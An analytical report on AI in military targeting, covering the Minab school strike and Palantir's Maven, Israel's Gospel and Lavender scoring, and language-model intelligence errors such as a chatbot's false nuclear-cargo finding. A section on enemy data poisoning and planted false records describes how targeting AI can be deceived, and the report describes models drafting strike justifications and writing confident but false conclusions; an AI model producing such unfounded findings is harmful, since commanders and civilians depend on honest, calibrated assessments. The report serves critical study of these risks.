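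Iranian authorities reported the first strikes in the area at about 10:45 a.m., at the start of Iran's working week. Satellite images reported by Newswav show at least six precise hits inside the naval compound and one on the school. Bloomberg found that two missiles struck the school building and its grounds.

Counts of the dead differ. In March, Military Times reported at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials, and Human Rights Watch (2026) reported at least 175. Several later counts are lower. Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) says that Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead and independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) lists 120 pupils, 26 members of staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. In March, the Iranian-American journalist Banafsheh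 Zand told Fox News that nobody outside the Iranian government had confirmed its figures (*Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*).

### The inquiries and the American replies

The Trump administration at first tried to attribute the strike to Iran. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* recounts that weapons analysts then identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had linked the impact to an American attack. But President Trump said in July that he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

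The Pentagon opened its formal inquiry in March under a general from outside Central Command. Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for several months. In October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. On 27 November, after the elections, ABC Color reported that the Pentagon had still not disclosed its conclusions. The most detailed account of the targeting failures therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously about an unpublished report.

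Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress seek to force the report's release. The House version would require the Pentagon to submit it to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. That deadline would have little effect as long as the Pentagon says the investigation is continuing.

The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran said in a report published on 17 September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime. According to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*, the investigators concluded that American forces had neither updated the school's details in their targeting databases nor confirmed that the building was a military objective. They wrote that this failure "went beyond mere negligence" and made the attack indiscriminate. They listed murals, school signs and playground areas that anyone could have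 identified from public information before the strike.

"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the mission has no judicial powers. The Pentagon declined to comment on the mission's report, and a White House spokeswoman said that Iran was the only party to have committed war crimes in the conflict. A senior administration official told Bloomberg that the United States does not target civilians, but this does not address the mission's finding of recklessness and a failure to check. Zand also told Fox News that the school served the children of IRGC navy personnel, and accused Iran of using civilians as shields. But the parents' jobs would not make the school a military objective.

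The finding of recklessness is harder to assess. The mission said that the United States aimed at the building while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian. An analyst had noticed changes in 2019, and other people had reportedly warned that intelligence was old, but the officer who approved the strike may have known neither fact. A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces as a whole, so it cannot use the lack of connection between its own databases as an excuse. A criminal case against one officer would normally depend on what that officer knew. If the relevant knowledge was scattered across several systems, convicting any individual could be very difficult even if the state had broken the law.

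### Human error or a fault in the software?

Former military officials told Semafor in March that people, not AI, were to blame for the strike. Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) summarises their account, in which analysts missed subtle but important changes in satellite images of the compound. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the case, similarly told Military Times that the missile had almost certainly gone to the coordinates it was given. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive part in choosing the target.

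Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data that go into Maven.

Militaries made the same kind of mistake before they had such software, which gives some support to this reading. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Planners meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but had the wrong location for it. The databases that should have caught the error still listed the embassy at its old address.

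The officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry also blame outdated data, but they think some staff at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven. According to the Los Angeles Times, some staff expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind potential targets. The officials could not explain where this expectation came from. People familiar with Palantir's contracts said that users of such tools often develop a working understanding of them that differs from the contract terms.

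These accounts are compatible. On the public evidence, people created the old classification and failed to correct it, and nothing suggests that Maven mistook a school for a barracks in an image. But staff who believe that software checks for stale data have less reason to check for it themselves, so the software can contribute to the error even when it works as intended.

Palantir may well be right about who was responsible for the data, but its statement leaves open whether Maven's display made the age of the Minab label easy to see. To settle this, investigators would need to find out what date, if any, appeared beside the label, whether anyone opened the images behind it, and what Palantir or the Pentagon had told users about checking for old data. The unpublished report may contain some answers. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, which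 suggests that such a check was technically possible, but not that the company had a duty to provide it earlier.

### What a human check would have needed

People reviewed the target, but they appear to have started from the same classification. If a planner asks a lawyer whether an IRGC naval facility is a lawful target, the lawyer can correctly say yes without learning that the building is a school. An officer who sees the lawyer's approval may then feel more confident, although the approval adds no evidence about the building.

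If five reviewers each had their own evidence and an even chance of catching the error, all five would miss it only about 3 times in 100. If they all had only the same label to go on, the fifth reviewer would add almost no protection.

A successful check would therefore have needed evidence from outside the target file, such as a recent satellite image. The accounts conflict over how much such an image would have shown. The former officials called the changes subtle, while the UN mission thought the school readily identifiable. They may have had different evidence in mind, since murals and signs are clearest from the street and an overhead view mostly shows walls, roofs and open ground. An analyst who already believed the site was a barracks might mistake a courtyard with painted lines for a parade ground. Comparing older and newer images would have shown the new wall and the separate entrance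 much more clearly than a single image.

The reviewer would also have needed to ask whether the school building was still part of the IRGC base. The IRGC still used the naval compound next door, so fresh intelligence about activity there could have seemed to confirm the label on the school. If the file gave the date when somebody had last confirmed the building's use, the reviewer would have had a reason to ask.

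The 2019 remarks could have prompted the same question if they had been in the target's database entry. An online search for schools near the coordinates could have too, although a planner would need permission and a suitable connection to run one from a classified workplace. Public sources may be incomplete or wrong, but a plausible sign that the building was a school would have been enough to justify a closer look, particularly since the law presumes that schools are civilian when there is doubt.

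Time was short because the administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, with more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. But the school had been there for about ten years and was not going to move. Minab therefore differs from the case of the truck near the depot, where waiting for a second drone might have meant losing the target. The planners could have checked the building weeks earlier, or left it off the first day's list and attacked the rest of the base. The need for surprise explains why they could not postpone the whole operation, but not why they had to strike this building on the first day.

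Civilian-protection staff might have assessed the site separately, but nobody from Central Command's team, which cuts had reduced from ten people to one, reviewed it. Such staff usually map the civilian surroundings and look for less risky ways to strike. It is unclear from Bloomberg's investigation whether these checks would have raised doubts. A specialist with the same old classification and no recent images might also have missed the school.

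Finally, reviewers would have needed to know that they could not count on Maven to detect old data, and to have the authority to remove a target because nobody had confirmed it recently. Knowing Maven's limits might have led someone to check the site, though it would not by itself have revealed the school.

### When an enemy corrupts the data

The data at Minab went wrong through neglect, but an enemy can also corrupt data on purpose. Data poisoning, in the strict sense, means tampering with the examples a model learns from, for instance by planting mislabelled images so that it fails to recognise a certain kind of vehicle. An enemy can also feed false information into the records a model processes, without altering the model itself. Armies have long used decoys and forged documents for this purpose, and AI can now generate fake images and reports in large numbers, as Homeland Security News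 Wire's *The Data Is the Target* warns.

Data fusion can make such deception more effective. If an enemy plants the same false claim in three apparently unrelated places, the software may count it as three sources. The enemy could use the claim to hide a real military site, or to make a civilian building look military so that an attack on it would damage the attacker's reputation. The harm may also go beyond what the enemy intended. Homeland Security News Wire argues that an attempt to fool one targeting system could cause economic losses, civilian deaths or escalation.

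Data from mixed sources can mislead analysts even when no one has tampered with it. The same article reports that the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The system had access to both signals intelligence and open-source data.

Public data are usually easier for an enemy to manipulate than a military's own sensors, so excluding them could reduce the military's exposure. But the public evidence about Minab was more accurate than the classified target record, and excluding it would have removed the school's website along with the forgeries. To keep public data and guard against manipulation, a military needs a record of where each item came from and when, which a merged label tends to leave out.

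## How a score turns a person or place into a target

The label on the school at Minab came from an old record that people had made. Software can also label people and places that no analyst has examined, by scoring how closely each one resembles known targets. Because one run can score a whole population, even a low error rate can put thousands of civilians on a list of suspected fighters.

### From features to a list

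Scoring starts with the measurable features of a person or place. For a man in a city under surveillance, these might include how often he changes phones, whom he calls and which chat groups he belongs to. Analysts collect the features of many people whose status they believe they know, and label each person "fighter" or "civilian". A machine-learning program then finds which combinations of features are more common among the labelled fighters. The resulting model can calculate a score, for instance from 1 to 100, from the features of someone nobody has labelled.

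A man with a score of 80 resembles the labelled fighters more closely than a man with a score of 60, but his score does not necessarily mean there is an 80 percent chance that he is a fighter. Developers can claim that only if they have checked that about 80 of every 100 people with his score are fighters, and they need to check again when conditions change. For example, someone who moves house and changes phones every few months may stand out in peacetime. After bombing has displaced most of a city, nearly everyone does both, so this behaviour becomes much weaker evidence.

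Commanders or their technical staff then set a threshold, and everyone who scores above it goes on the list. Calculation alone cannot settle where the threshold should be, because that depends on how many civilians a force is prepared to list wrongly to find one more fighter. They make this judgement once, and it then applies to thousands of people they have never considered individually. An officer who later opens one man's file may not know what the threshold was when the man was listed.

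The labels involve human judgement too. If analysts label police officers and rescue workers as fighters because they work for the enemy's government, the model will give high scores to other people who live and communicate in similar ways. Raising the threshold may not help, since some of these people will score as high as real fighters. Tests against the same labels would not reveal the problem, because the model's scores would match them.

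### Why a low error rate can produce a bad list

An officer looking at a name on the list needs to know the list's precision, which is the share of listed people who really are fighters. Precision depends on three other numbers. Sensitivity is the share of all fighters that the system lists. The false-positive rate is the share of all civilians that it wrongly lists. The base rate is the share of the whole population who are fighters. The formula is:

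precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))]

In a hypothetical territory with 1,000,000 adults, 30,000 are fighters, so the base rate is 3 percent. A system with 90 percent sensitivity lists 27,000 of the fighters and misses 3,000. If its false-positive rate is 1 percent, it also lists 9,700 of the 970,000 civilians. Fighters then make up 73.6 percent of the 36,700 people listed, which is the list's precision, and more than one listed person in four is a civilian. A system with the same sensitivity but a false-positive rate of 10 percent would list 97,000 civilians, and its precision would be 21.8 percent.

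Now suppose that staff want more targets and lower the threshold of the better system. Its sensitivity rises to 95 percent and its false-positive rate to 3 percent. The list gains 1,500 fighters and 19,400 civilians. Only about 7 percent of the new names belong to fighters, because the fighters who were easiest to recognise were already on the list. The precision of the whole list drops to just under half, which still greatly overstates how likely a newly added name is to belong to a fighter.

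Precision also changes from place to place. In a district where most civilians have fled and 30 percent of the remaining adults are fighters, the original system would have a precision of about 97 percent. In a quiet district where 0.3 percent of adults are fighters, it would be about 21 percent. Even with the same model and threshold, precision measured in the first district would be a very poor guide to precision in the second.

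### How much a reviewer can correct

A human reviewer checks the 36,700 names from the 1 percent case and keeps 95 percent of the fighters, or 25,650. If the reviewer uses independent evidence to remove half of the civilians, 4,850 remain and precision rises to 84.1 percent. If the reviewer reads the same data that the model used and removes only a tenth of the civilians, 8,730 remain and precision is 74.6 percent.

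| | Fighters on the list | Civilians on the list | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 27,000 | 9,700 | 73.6% |
| Review with independent evidence | 25,650 | 4,850 | 84.1% |
| Review of the same data | 25,650 | 8,730 | 74.6% |

The second reviewer has read tens of thousands of files to raise the share of fighters on the list by one percentage point. The unreviewed list has about 2.8 fighters for every civilian. Review multiplies that ratio by the share of fighters kept, divided by the share of civilians kept. With independent evidence, the multiplier is 0.95 ÷ 0.5, or 1.9. With the same data, it is 0.95 ÷ 0.9, or less than 1.06. If a reviewer approves nearly everyone, the multiplier is close to 1, however long each approval takes.

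A civilian is on this list because his data look like a fighter's. As at Minab, review therefore adds little unless the reviewer has evidence that the model did not use, or can interpret the original material more accurately than the model. For example, according to a December 2024 Washington Post investigation of Israel's targeting software, Hamas members often used the Arabic word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and an Israeli language tool could not tell their calls from conversations about fruit. An Arabic speaker who listened to the whole call might have known the difference, but a reviewer who saw only a note that the man had used a suspicious word would not have.

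### The Gospel

Israel's Gospel system proposes buildings and other places as targets, while Lavender concerns people. Both drew wide attention after Israel began bombing Gaza in response to the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people.

The Israeli military announced on 2 November 2023 that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets in Gaza. Aviv Kohavi, who had recently retired as chief of staff, said that year that the system generated 100 targets a day, whereas analysts had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza. These figures count targets and do not include an error rate. *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (OPB, 2023) reported the military's claim that the Gospel reduced civilian casualties, along with critics' warnings that the system was unproven at best.

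Most accounts of how the Gospel works come from people who spoke anonymously to The Washington Post. They said it combines hundreds of predictive algorithms, which process intercepted communications, satellite images and social networks, and returns the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other targets. An analyst vets each recommendation before a senior officer adds it to the "target bank", the military's store of targets. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide digging above buried rockets. A former officer said the tools cut a week of work to 30 minutes.

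Fabric over a hole is fairly well suited to scoring, because an analyst can check the photograph for other signs of digging. But farmers may use the same fabric, and there are probably many more farmers than buried rockets. A house that militants are said to use is harder to score, because it may look exactly like the house next door from above. Its status depends on who is inside and what they are doing, and both can change within a day.

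Former senior officials also told The Washington Post that reports to top commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or from human sources. An analyst could click through to the underlying information, but one official doubted that even the people who wrote the reports knew which findings came from an algorithm. A commander reading such a report could not have allowed for the algorithm's error rate, even if somebody had measured it. An internal audit had found one language-processing tool less accurate than a human officer.

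### Lavender and "Where's Daddy?"

The most detailed account of Lavender is *‘Lavender’* (2024), which the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine published with its sister site Local Call. It relies mainly on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war. They said that Lavender drew on mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost every resident a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Four of the six said that it had marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior.

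One officer, whom the magazine calls B., said that 37,000 was the peak and that the total kept changing with the definition of a Hamas operative. The figure therefore counts potential targets under one definition, not strikes or deaths. The similar length of the invented list, 36,700 names, is a coincidence. Lavender's sensitivity and false-positive rate are not public.

Three people familiar with the systems separately told The Washington Post that Lavender gave people scores. Features that raised a score included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, frequent changes of address and phone number, and appearing in Hamas files. Yossi Sariel, who later commanded Israel's signals-intelligence unit, had recommended similar features in a book on human-machine teams published under a pen name. Such links can be very weak evidence. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies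 of AI systems in military targeting support*, warns that such a system could mark people who merely went to the same school as a fighter.

A source who had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that the training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, and that the team counted civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. He thought this made the system more likely to select civilians. Other sources said Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people who shared a name and nickname with an operative.

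The head of the signals unit's AI centre, identified only as "Colonel Yoav", spoke on the record about the threshold, at least in an earlier system. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, footage of which +972 Magazine obtained, he described a machine that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". He added that people take the final decisions. B. said that in wartime, on days without enough targets, his colleagues attacked people with lower ratings while superiors shouted at them to bring more. With a broader definition, the machine began to pick out police and civil defence workers. This is to be expected, since most of the people just below a threshold are likely to be civilians.

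The officers said that about two weeks into the war, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found the system 90 percent accurate. The army then approved its lists for general use. After that, officers did not have to look at the raw intelligence or ask why the system had picked someone. For junior targets, the only remaining check was whether the person was a man, because the militant groups have no women in their military wings. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human". This check cannot protect a civilian man. If one in ten of the civilians on the invented list were women, removing all of them would raise precision only from 73.6 to 75.6 percent.

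"Where's Daddy?" was one of several programs that, on this account, tracked the people on the lists and alerted an officer when they entered their family homes. The officer then marked the house for bombing. Tracking added another source of error, because Lavender could classify a man correctly while the tracking software followed a phone he no longer had. B. said most of the mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or somebody else. If a list is 90 percent precise and the link between a person and a phone is correct 90 percent of the time, about 81 alerts in 100 will concern a fighter who is there.

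Another source told +972 Magazine that he once added about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. In retrospect, he said, it seemed a serious decision, and one that did not require a high rank. He had in effect widened the list, much as lowering the threshold would have done.

The officers also described limits on civilian deaths. Two of them said that in the first weeks, the army permitted killing up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative. B. recalled that the limit fell to five after a week and later rose again. The sources said that for some senior commanders, the army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths.

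### What the Israeli military disputes

The military accepts that Lavender exists but describes it differently. In a statement printed in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it says Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, and not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack. The military denies using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether a person is one. It says that analysts must examine each target independently and that commanders assess the expected civilian harm for each strike. A few days later a military spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, again defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information, UPI (2024) reported.

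The military's denial that any system predicts who is a terrorist is hard to reconcile with the colonel's lecture and with three people's descriptions of Lavender's scores. The denial could still be accurate in a narrow sense if the military treats a score as information and only the analyst's conclusion as an identification. Its denial of a list of people eligible for attack raises a similar problem of wording, because a list of potential targets becomes a list of targets if nobody checks it.

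Official policy may well have required an independent examination, but much of the disagreement is over whether officers followed it. Kingsley (2024), in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, reported for the New York Times that at least eight officers said the amount of verification varied between units. Some officers would confirm someone as a militant only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The military replied that this was never its policy, and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

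The Washington Post found similar variation. Vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender could take from three minutes to five hours. Two people said that the military had required two pieces of human intelligence to back up a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops attacked people with no corroboration, and another person said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target be male. B.'s figure of 20 seconds may therefore be true of his own work but not typical of the whole military.

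+972 Magazine's sources also disagree about timing. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. Another said the tracking lists did not include everyone Lavender had marked until some weeks later, after ground troops had entered Gaza. If the first source is right, much of the bombing of junior militants took place before the army approved Lavender's lists for general use. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the military's use of AI seems to have been more about speed than accuracy, but that nobody can fully verify the reported claims without access to the systems.

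### What "90 percent accuracy" could mean

The staff who tested Lavender reportedly drew their sample from people it had already selected, so the 90 percent figure most naturally means precision, the share of listed people who were correctly listed. On a list of 37,000, about 3,700 people would then be wrongly listed. Even this precision would be demanding, because a system with 90 percent sensitivity could reach it in the invented territory only by wrongly listing no more than about 1 civilian in 320.

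"Accuracy" often has another meaning, the share of all people whom a system classifies correctly. The cruder of the two invented systems is 90 percent accurate in this sense because it correctly classifies 27,000 fighters and 873,000 civilians, although nearly four-fifths of the people on its list are civilians. A system that listed nobody would be 97 percent accurate. If 90 percent meant sensitivity, the figure would not show how many civilians were on the list.

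Even if the figure means precision, it is unclear what the staff counted as correct. +972 Magazine describes the result in one place as accuracy in identifying affiliation with Hamas, and in another as showing that 10 percent of the targets did not belong to its military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza, so many people could have been affiliated with it without being fighters. If a tenth of the people the staff marked as correct had only civilian jobs, the precision for fighters would be 81 percent.

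The sample's size matters much less than the evidence the checkers used. With 300 names, chance alone would rarely move the result by more than three or four percentage points. But if the checkers read the same phone records as the model, they would have confirmed many of its mistakes. The result would also hold only for the threshold and population at the time. The base rate in northern Gaza probably rose when civilians left, which would have improved precision, while the constant swapping of phones would have reduced it. Viveros Álvarez adds that a stated success rate can mislead when a system keeps learning from changing data.

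### Rules of engagement and software

Rules of engagement set whom a force may attack and how much harm to others it may risk. At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, Israel's high command gave mid-ranking officers authority to strike even the lowest-ranking fighters and to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike, according to Kingsley. In earlier wars with Hamas, officers could sometimes risk up to five civilian deaths and only rarely ten or more. An order on 8 October allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total, and the high command removed that limit two days later. In November it halved the number of civilians officers could endanger when striking low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat.

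The evidence for these changes is stronger than the evidence for most claims about Lavender. The newspaper interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, reviewed dozens of military records and checked the orders with officers who knew them. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said they remained lawful. The first order came about two weeks before the reported approval of Lavender's lists, so that approval cannot explain it.

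The number of civilians killed depends heavily on the rules for strikes, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose that 100 strikes each destroy a house containing one listed man and five civilians. If the list is 90 percent precise, the strikes kill 510 civilians, including 10 misidentified men. With a perfect list, 100 strikes would still kill 500 civilians. Under these rules, a better model would spare very few people, although it would prevent the ten strikes that kill 60 people without hitting any fighter.

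Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, put more weight on the rules of engagement. In a footnote, they call the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect" and say that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules. The Washington Post investigation they cite supports them in reporting decision times of three minutes to five hours, but its accounts of missing corroboration and of checks only that the target was male do not.

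The rules are also difficult to separate from the software. Commanders choose the confidence level they will accept, and software applies that threshold to each person. According to B., Israel had not routinely tracked junior fighters before the war, so permission to strike tens of thousands of them would have had less effect without automated lists. Kingsley faults both the weaker safeguards and the adoption of an unproven AI system for finding targets on a vast scale.

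Officers also relied on a statistical model to estimate how many civilians a strike would kill, which they needed for the proportionality assessment. Seventeen soldiers and officials described it to Kingsley. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each with pre-war levels to estimate how many residents had stayed. Officers then typically assumed that people in a building had left at the same rate as the rest of the sector. If a building had 40 residents before the war and 80 percent of the sector had left, the estimate would be eight, well within a limit of 20. But the building could be empty, or it could be sheltering three displaced families as well as its own residents.

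Power cuts and network failures could make an occupied sector look empty, and hours often passed between the estimate and the strike. Two US military officials said that from November 2023 American special-operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the model's assessments were catastrophically imprecise. The Israeli military did not answer the newspaper's questions about the model, but said its methods in general followed the law. Eleven officers involved in selecting targets told Kingsley that the military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even in reviews after strikes, so they had almost no way to find out how often the estimates were wrong.

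## How language models write threat assessments

Armed forces now use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, to summarise intelligence and reportedly to rank targets. An officer who sees a score of 80 beside a name has to ask what the number means, but a language model can write a paragraph that already interprets the evidence. The officer gets a conclusion with reasons, written much as a colleague would write it, and may see no sign of how weak the evidence is.

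### From a score to a finished argument

A language model learns from a large body of text to predict which word, or part of a word, is likely to come next, and it writes by repeating that prediction. Developers train it further to follow instructions. In intelligence work, other software may first search a collection of records for passages relevant to the analyst's question and add them to the model's input. The model then writes an answer from those passages and patterns in its training data.

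Each step can introduce errors. The search may miss a record. The model may combine two records about different things, or present a possibility in a record as fact. It may also add a detail that is in none of the records, which is known as a hallucination. The same process generates right and wrong sentences, so the wrong ones usually read just as well. Vague or clumsy writing in a human analyst's report sometimes shows that the analyst did not understand the subject well, but a model's output rarely contains such clues.

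The records on the truck near the depot included a film of a vehicle stopping at dusk, a radio signal from the same road and a month-old report of a similar vehicle at another depot. A model might summarise them as "a military truck previously seen at a second depot returned at dusk while in radio contact". Every part of that sentence resembles something in the records, but nobody has established that the two vehicles were the same, that either was military, or that the signal came from the truck. A display that listed the three matches separately, with a score for each, would have shown that all three were uncertain.

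Small errors add up over a whole document. Suppose an assessment contains 20 factual statements, and each independently has a 98 percent chance of being right. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 67 percent. About one in three such assessments would contain at least one error, even though a test that scored each statement separately would show the model to be 98 percent accurate.

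To express doubt in intelligence reports, analysts conventionally describe how a source could have known something, separate observations from inferences and state their confidence. A language model can write all of these parts even if nobody has done the work behind them. Readers can't rely on its stated confidence unless someone has compared such statements with the facts. Other kinds of AI can also misstate their confidence. Military Times reports that an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions in 2021 while rating its confidence at 90 percent.

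A language model's accuracy is also harder to measure. A guest on PBS's *The hidden dangers of AI in modern warfare* contrasted language models with earlier military AI, which developers trained on data for a single task. Testers can count how often an image model marks vehicles correctly. A chatbot that answers whatever an analyst types has no single error rate, and good results on radio intercepts are weak evidence of its accuracy on shipping documents.

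Human analysts also drop qualifications and misread sources, and they cannot read thousands of pages in a minute. A summary that links every statement to its source may be easier to check than a colleague's summary from memory. But the links help only if someone opens them, and they do not reveal records that the search missed.

### The Chinese cargo ship

An error of this kind nearly led the US military to board a Chinese cargo ship in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported the incident for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

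An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot's output combined public sources with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) and led to the false conclusion that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst had AI rewrite this finding as a standard intelligence report, then sent it out. Military decision-makers are used to treating such reports as reliable, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026).

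Commanders began preparing an interception. Armed personnel were getting ready to board, and military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely. They found that the analyst had used AI to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the operation. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

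The account is based on four anonymous sources. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and the Pacific branch did not respond to CNN, and that Central Command did not immediately answer a request for comment. CNN did not establish what the ship was carrying or specify where it was going.

Retellings of CNN's story also differ on how the chatbot got its material. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that the chatbot drew on classified data and public sources. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst fed it both kinds of material. This matters because an analyst who supplied the material would have had the originals at hand to compare with the answer, but if the chatbot retrieved it, the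 analyst may never have seen some of the evidence in the report.

CNN could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Its use of secret intelligence suggests a government system, but that may not have affected its accuracy much. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones, Hindustan Times reports.

Nobody has publicly explained how the error arose. The model may have invented the finding, confused two shipments, or mistaken an ordinary industrial product for a nuclear component. Some pumps, valves and metals have both civilian and nuclear uses. Anyone who read the manifest could probably have caught an invented finding, but it might have taken a nuclear engineer to judge what an ambiguous pump was for.

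The finding also deserved suspicion because such cargoes are very rare. Suppose that one ship in 100,000 carries nuclear weapons components, and that a chatbot always detects them but wrongly reports them on one ordinary manifest in 1,000. Among 100,000 manifests, it would produce one true alarm and about 100 false ones, so each alarm would have about a 1 percent chance of being true. If the military already had reason to suspect this ship, the chance was higher. But a polished report does not show how much of its conclusion comes from earlier suspicion and how much from the chatbot.

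One source told CNN that similar errors had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community. More than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel had used the department's GenAI.mil service and entered tens of millions of prompts within five months, according to TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*. If one prompt in a million led to a false finding in a formal report, 20 million prompts would lead to 20 such findings. Different parts of the government also use different tools under different safety standards, and several officials told CNN that there is no single set of standards for verifying the tools' output.

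### Why officials caught the error

Public accounts do not identify who examined the report or give the reason, but they do show that the officials asked how the analyst had produced it. Rereading the text for consistency might not have revealed the error, since a false identification can fit with every other sentence. The officials needed evidence from outside the report, and the intelligence on the manifest was probably the most useful. They may also have been able to ask the analyst where the finding came from.

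Other circumstances probably helped. Boarding a Chinese ship could have led to a confrontation with China, so commanders had a strong reason of their own to make sure. The operation was also a single, unusual one, whereas the school at Minab was among more than 1,000 targets in a day. Until anyone boarded the ship, commanders could recall the aircraft and lose little except fuel and surprise.

The check therefore met most of the five conditions. The officials had independent information, enough time to use it, the authority to stop, and an operation they could still cancel. It is less clear whether they understood the chatbot's limits beforehand or learned about them from this report.

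The outcome does not prove that human review works. The report had circulated across the military and commanders had sent up aircraft before anyone found the error. According to TechRadar, no information is available on which checks, if any, the report passed before it reached the people preparing the operation. News coverage also skews toward errors that were caught, because a report with an undetected error would usually look correct. If the analyst had named a small boat with no powerful government behind it, fewer officials might have rechecked the report.

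### What Claude reportedly does in Maven

The most specific public claim about a language model in targeting comes from a Military Times article on the use of Claude in Maven. According to the article, Claude ranked targets "semi-autonomously" by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. The article gives no source for this, so the claim is weaker than its frequent repetition suggests.

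Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on the subject, said in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military integrated language models, including Claude, and 5,000 afterwards. These figures describe how many targets Maven could process, not how many were attacked, and "process" could mean anything from sorting an entry to preparing a complete strike file. Her account does not show what instructions Claude received or how often officers and lawyers changed its drafts.

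*AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has since cancelled Anthropic's contract in a dispute over the company's safety restrictions and turned to OpenAI. The two reported functions still matter because another company's model could perform them.

A model asked to rank targets by strategic importance has to interpret a vague phrase. Two officers who disagree about whether a bridge matters more than a radar station can explain their reasons and discover that they expect different things from the campaign. A model can also give reasons, but it generates them as text, and they may not describe what produced the ranking. A target with a well-written file could rank above one with a thin file simply because the first file contains more phrases that sound important.

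Using a model to draft legal justifications carries a more serious risk, because a justification argues for one side. A lawyer assessing whether the truck near the depot is a lawful target can conclude that it is not, but a model told to justify the strike will usually do so. The draft may cover distinction, proportionality and precautions in the right order even though nobody has assessed any of them. If the file calls the truck "ammunition resupply", the draft will probably read the same whether the truck is carrying shells or grain.

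A model could also help the lawyer by listing what the file lacks, such as a view of the cargo. Whether Maven's drafts do this is not public.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested what language models recommend in simulated crises. The largest recent experiment, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. In the half that concerned escalation, each model advised a nuclear-armed state, choosing between no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, and a threat or use of nuclear force. The researchers asked every question five times, shuffling the answer options each time, and collected about 380,000 responses across all the scenarios.

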